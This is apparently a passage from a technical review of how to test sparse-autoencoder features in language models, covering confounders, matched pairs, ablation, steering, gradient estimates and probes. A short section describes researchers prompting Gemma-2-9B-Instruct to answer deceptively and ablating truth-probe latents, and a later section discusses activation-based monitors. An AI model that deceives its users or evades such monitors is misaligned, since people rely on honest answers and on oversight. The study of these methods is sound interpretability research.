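The overlap of 0.39 suggests that some latents do follow meaning. But latents that fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence, and whose automatic labels described its content, failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. Tests in English alone would not reveal this. Karne recorded only the final token, so some of these latents may have fired earlier in the Serbian sentence without being counted.

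A researcher can use matched pairs to estimate how much of a score comes from the target concept. Suppose a feature averages 5 units higher on French texts than on other texts, but translating a text into French raises the feature's value by only 1 unit. Language then seems to account for about a fifth of the gap.

Sometimes no exact pairs exist. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs images from two groups, such as handwritten 2s and 3s, so that the total distance between their internal representations is as small as possible. But pairing alone doesn't remove confounding from d or W1. If every text gets a partner, the average difference within pairs equals the difference in means, however the texts are paired. In the recipe example, at least 60 of the 100 pairs would join a French recipe to a news report in another language, and the average difference would still be 4.8.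 Dropping those 60 pairs would reduce it to about zero.

### Links that are not one-to-one

Even when the groups are perfectly matched, looking for one feature per concept can be a mistake. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. In the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, the latents that contributed most to the total activation tended to be the least interpretable and the most redundant. The ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

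A latent may combine concepts because they often occur together. In the simplified model of *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE with a limited number of active latents can reconstruct its input more accurately by combining such concepts into one latent. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) planted known directions for five motion concepts in synthetic data and found a latent that mixed concepts. Its cosine similarity was 0.61 with one component of velocity and 0.44 with direction of motion, where 1 would be a perfect match. Matched pairs would correctly show that such a latent responds to both concepts, so a label naming only one would be wrong.

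A good feature can also look weak because it covers only part of the concept. Suppose each of five latents has an activation of 1 on a different fifth of the French texts and 0 on everything else. Each latent has a W1 of 0.2, a d of about 0.71 and an AUC of 0.6. The largest of the five activations on each text separates French from non-French texts perfectly, with a W1 of 1 and an AUC of 1.

Klotz and colleagues found that combinations of latents consistently matched attributes better than the best single latent. When they allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer. One latent can also serve several attributes. For example, "yellow head" and "yellow throat" might both use a latent for yellow, along with latents for the body part. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that some concepts occupy a curved region of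 the model's internal space and that each latent may cover only a patch of it. Someone examining those latents separately could then find no meaning in them, or infer a false one.

A researcher can find out how many latents a concept needs by fitting a linear classifier to the best one, two, five and so on, and seeing when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses such classifiers and compares them with one that uses the full internal state. The held-out data are essential because, in Klotz and colleagues' tests, even untrained SAEs matched attributes better as their size increased.

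### A procedure for testing the link

These steps apply to a feature, or a small set of features, that has already passed the tests for chance.

1. **List the likely confounders.** Compare the groups on length, topic, format and common words, and train a simple classifier on the text alone. Format deserves particular attention, because Tan and colleagues found that AI agents searching for latents had trouble separating it from the concept.
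2. **Test matched pairs.** Change only the target, and divide the average change in activation by the original difference in means. If exact pairs are unavailable, match texts as closely as possible and drop the poor matches.
3. **Score within strata.** Recalculate the difference in means, d and W1 within each level of every suspected confounder. Collect more texts for any stratum that has few from one group.
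4. **Insert cues.** Add the feature's most activating words to comparison texts, and add random words to another copy of the same texts. A larger rise from the feature's own words shows that the cue is enough to activate it.
5. **Paraphrase.** Rewrite target texts without those words, and have people check that the target is still present. In Karne's study, native speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones.
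6. **Use a second dataset.** Keep the feature fixed and score it on texts from another source, preferably one where the suspected confounder is absent or reversed, such as French news and English recipes. Score other latents with similar firing rates too, as the neutrino study does, to see whether the feature stands out.

A feature that passes on recipes but fails on news may still deserve a label, but the label should be "French recipes".

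## Does the model use the feature?

A feature can track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. Replacing every later layer would change the output but leave Cohen's d and the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) unchanged. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher therefore has to change the feature and measure the effect on the output.

### Ablation, steering and gradients

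Ablation removes a feature's activation to test how the model uses it. For an SAE latent, this usually means subtracting the latent's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the internal state, then running the rest of the model. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of setting it to zero. Steering tests the effect of more activation by adding a chosen multiple of the feature's direction to the internal state, whether or not the feature is already active.

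Both methods need a separate run of the model for every feature and text. Ablating 16,384 latents one at a time on 200 texts would take about 3.3 million runs. A gradient gives an estimate with far less computation. It contains a slope for each coordinate of the internal state, which is how fast the output would change if that coordinate rose slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to determine how to adjust a network, produces all the slopes for one text. The researcher multiplies each slope by the change that the intervention would make to that coordinate, then adds the results. If an ablation would lower two coordinates by 2 and 1, and their slopes are 0.3 and −0.1, the estimated effect is −0.6 + 0.1, or −0.5.

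The gradient describes only the start of a push. If the output curves, the estimate gets worse as the push gets larger.

### What observed activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recording the model's output on every text along with the activations generally cannot replace interventions as a test of whether the model uses a feature.

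Take an internal state with two coordinates that are always equal. Both are 3 or 5, equally often, on French texts, and 0 or 2, equally often, on other texts. In large samples, the first coordinate has a d of 3 and a W1 of 3. The output is also equal to this shared value on every text. Three different models would fit these observations:

| Output of the model | Effect of adding 1 to the first coordinate |
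|---|---|
| The first coordinate | +1 |
| The second coordinate | 0 |
| Six times the second minus five times the first | −5 |

We cannot distinguish these models using the observed texts, because the coordinates always change together in them. Steering changes only the first coordinate, which produces combinations of values for which the models give different outputs. With other multiples, steering could have an effect of any size, positive or negative.

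A push can move activations at least partly outside the directions along which the observed activations vary. If the output could be any function in a broad class, no statistic computed from the observed activations and targets determines the size or even the sign of such a push's effect. This general result applies to d, W1 and AUC, although Guo and colleagues did not test W1 as a measure of separation between groups.

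In their experiments, the condition nearly always held. They compared prompts with the same answer and the same length, at most 11 at a time. Eleven points can vary along at most 10 directions, while the models' internal states have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates per token. For the typical latent, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering push lay outside the observed directions. Thousands of varied texts would cover many more directions, and the theorem does not apply to a push that stays entirely within them.

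Even then, a line fitted to observed data can mislead. Guo and colleagues split the error of such a line, called a linear probe, into three parts. The first comes from correlated quantities, as in the example with two equal coordinates. The second comes from curvature. If a feature is −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the fitted line has a slope of 1, but moving the feature slightly from either value changes the output about three times as much as the line predicts.

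The third part arises in ablation, when the model is most sensitive on the texts where there is most to remove. Suppose a feature is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is a quarter of its square. The probe predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.5 on average, which is the real drop, while the gradient estimate is a drop of 1. The probe is right here because its fitted line happens to pass through the ablated state. The gradient estimate is too large because it does not account for the curve flattening as the feature falls to 0. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which prediction works better in real models.

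### Predictions tested against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer in each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and adding and subtracting. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer. The probe was a line relating that log-probability to the projection of the final token's internal state onto the latent's direction.

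The table shows how well each method predicted the effect of ablating one latent on one prompt. The sign columns leave out ablations that had no effect.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
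| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement is below the 50% expected by chance because Guo and colleagues counted predictions of zero as misses, not because the probe usually predicted the wrong sign. The probe used only the final token, so it predicted zero change for any latent that was inactive there. Averaging over tokens mostly fixed this problem, but the averaged probes still disagreed in sign with the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and typically predicted effects 3 to 18 times as large.

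The gradient also estimated the effects of steering well, except for very large pushes. For small pushes, it matched the sign of the real effect in all 380 cases where the researchers had chosen latents by their probe slopes. It remained fairly accurate for pushes as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half its own value in 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers chose the latents.

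Another experiment is closer to how d is usually used. For each task, the researchers chose up to ten latents by each of several rules, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Two of the rules compared the prompts in the highest and lowest thirds of answer log-probability, one by the difference in mean activation and the other by a rank test, which is closely related to AUC. A third rule chose latents by gradient. Its latents had larger effects than those chosen by the rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by the difference in means in 24. On Gemma-2-2B, though, the average advantage over the difference in means was about zero.

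### The "Turkish" example

The main ranking method in the study was FDFI, which scores how much each latent helps to predict the output after allowing for correlations among latents. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the one ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though it changed the internal state only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both increases.

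This case is an illustration, not independent evidence, because Guo and colleagues chose it by a rule that required the gradient-selected latents to do better. On two other prompts from the task, neither ablation changed the probability of the answer by more than 0.014. Their wider comparison, across 28 combinations of model and task, is more informative. FDFI's top-ranked latent was the one with the strongest response to steering in only 3 combinations, about as many as expected by chance, compared with 16 for the gradient. The researchers steered each latent by an amount equal to its highest activation. When they ablated whole sets of latents instead, FDFI did much better, and its disadvantage relative to the gradient was not statistically clear.

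FDFI uses a transport map associated with the Wasserstein distance between normal distributions, but only to remove correlations among latents. It does not measure the distance between a target group and a comparison group, so its results do not test W1.

### Truth probes and SHAP scores

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a probe direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and ablated 16 SAE latents. They then measured how often the ablation switched the model's answer between "True" and "False", and how much it changed the probe's output.

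| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers switched | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model uses the probe's direction, since removing the whole direction switched 18.1% of answers. However, a latent's alignment with the probe poorly predicted whether it contributed to this effect. Latents aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the latents that were high on both lists, but switched half as many answers. The two lists shared only 12 of their top 100 latents.

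The weak result for gradients may not contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two studies used gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the average size of their slopes alone. A latent that almost never fires ranks high on such a list if its slope is steep, even though ablating it changes nothing. Guo and colleagues multiplied the slope by the activation that ablation would remove. The best selection in the table also took activation into account, so a latent's activation carries useful information about its effect.

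Even a strong effect may not be the one a researcher wants. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the latents that were high on both lists switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation biased the model toward "False" rather than making it honest.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one contributes in combination with the others. They trained a small classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from 116 latents in GPT-2 Small, and scored the latents with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. The rank correlations between the three methods' scores were 0.42 to 0.80. They then steered each latent and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful"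 over "awful". The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.20 to 0.28), and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction.

Part of the mismatch was to be expected, because the scores explained the added classifier and not GPT-2's own output. Still, three methods agreed with one another much better than any of them agreed with the interventions. Because d and W1 have even more of their calculation in common than those methods do, agreement between them is no better evidence that a model uses a feature.

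### Directions that detect and directions that control

The direction with the highest d can differ from the best direction for an intervention. For example, suppose two groups differ by 2 on one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 4, and by 1 on another, where it is 0.5, and the coordinates are independent within each group. The direction with the highest possible d, called the Fisher discriminant, puts nearly all its weight on the second coordinate and has a d of 2.06. The direction from one group's mean to the other's puts twice as much weight on the first coordinate as on the second, and its d is only 0.62. But it has the largest raw difference in means of any direction of the same length.

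In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a series of directions between these two extremes in three language models, using truthfulness and sentiment as concepts. For a fair comparison, they chose the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best detectors. Dividing by the spread, which makes d useful for detection, can therefore be a disadvantage when choosing a steering direction.

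The mean difference can fail too. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B-it with questions about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering along the mean difference made the model invent more answers. One SAE latent fired on 88% of the questions about invented things and on none of the others. If it had the same activation whenever it fired, its Cohen's d would be about 3.8. Amplifying the latent by up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often, and ablating the 500 neurons that best separated the questions had no effect.

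In the same model, a single direction both distinguished and changed another behaviour. It separated answers in plain JSON, a data format, from answers wrapped in code-block markers, and adding it removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions did so. A direction can therefore have high separation whether or not adding it changes the model's behaviour.

### Detection, monitoring and first filters

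Someone who only wants to know when a concept is present doesn't need the model to use the feature. A latent that reliably fires on French text can be used to route messages to a French-speaking team, even if ablating it has no effect on the model. Likewise, the invented-places latent failed as a control but could still be a useful warning sign of invented facts if it performs as well on new questions. A monitor's usefulness depends on how often it misses the concept or raises a false alarm on the kind of text it will be used on.

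Activation statistics can also find features the model uses. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, ablating these sets lowered accuracy more than ablating other latents with similar activity. In one case, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. The selection rule was based on consistent activity, not separation from a comparison group, so the result supports screening by activations in general more than it supports d or W1.

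The same study shows why a useful latent may be a poor way to control the model. When the researchers removed one latent in many contexts, the changes in the output rarely pointed in a single direction. For instance, a latent that helps the model copy a word favours a different word in each prompt.

A separation score narrows the search better in some cases than in others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy at each layer of speech-recognition models with the benefit of steering at that layer. The rank correlation was 0.004 for speaker gender in one model and 0.64 for speaker age in another. Guo and colleagues regard discovery scores as useful for finding candidates. A researcher who filters by d should keep a long list, since a cutoff at the top 20 would have dropped the latent that mattered for "Turkish". Adding the features with the largest gradient estimates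 takes only one backward pass per text and catches some that d misses because they separate the groups poorly.

### The test for each aim

| Aim | Test |
|---|---|
| Detect or monitor a concept | Measure misses and false alarms on new texts from the intended source, with the concept as common as it will be in use |
| Show that the model relies on a feature | Ablate it on held-out texts, and compare the effect with that of ablating features of similar frequency and strength |
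| Control the output | Steer at the intended strength on new prompts, and compare with random directions and the mean difference at an equal side effect on neutral text |
| Find candidates for ablation or steering | Combine a separation score with gradient estimates, then run the real intervention on the best of them |

Ablating the feature should also change the intended output much more than other outputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this by dividing the change in the targeted output by the average change in the rest. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did only general damage. For a French latent, the equivalent check is whether ablation makes prediction worse on French text but leaves it about the same on other languages.

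A model may use a feature even if ablating it has no effect. For example, if the output depends on the larger of two latents and both are equally active, the output changes only when both are removed. Ablating the leading candidates together as well as separately can reveal such backups.
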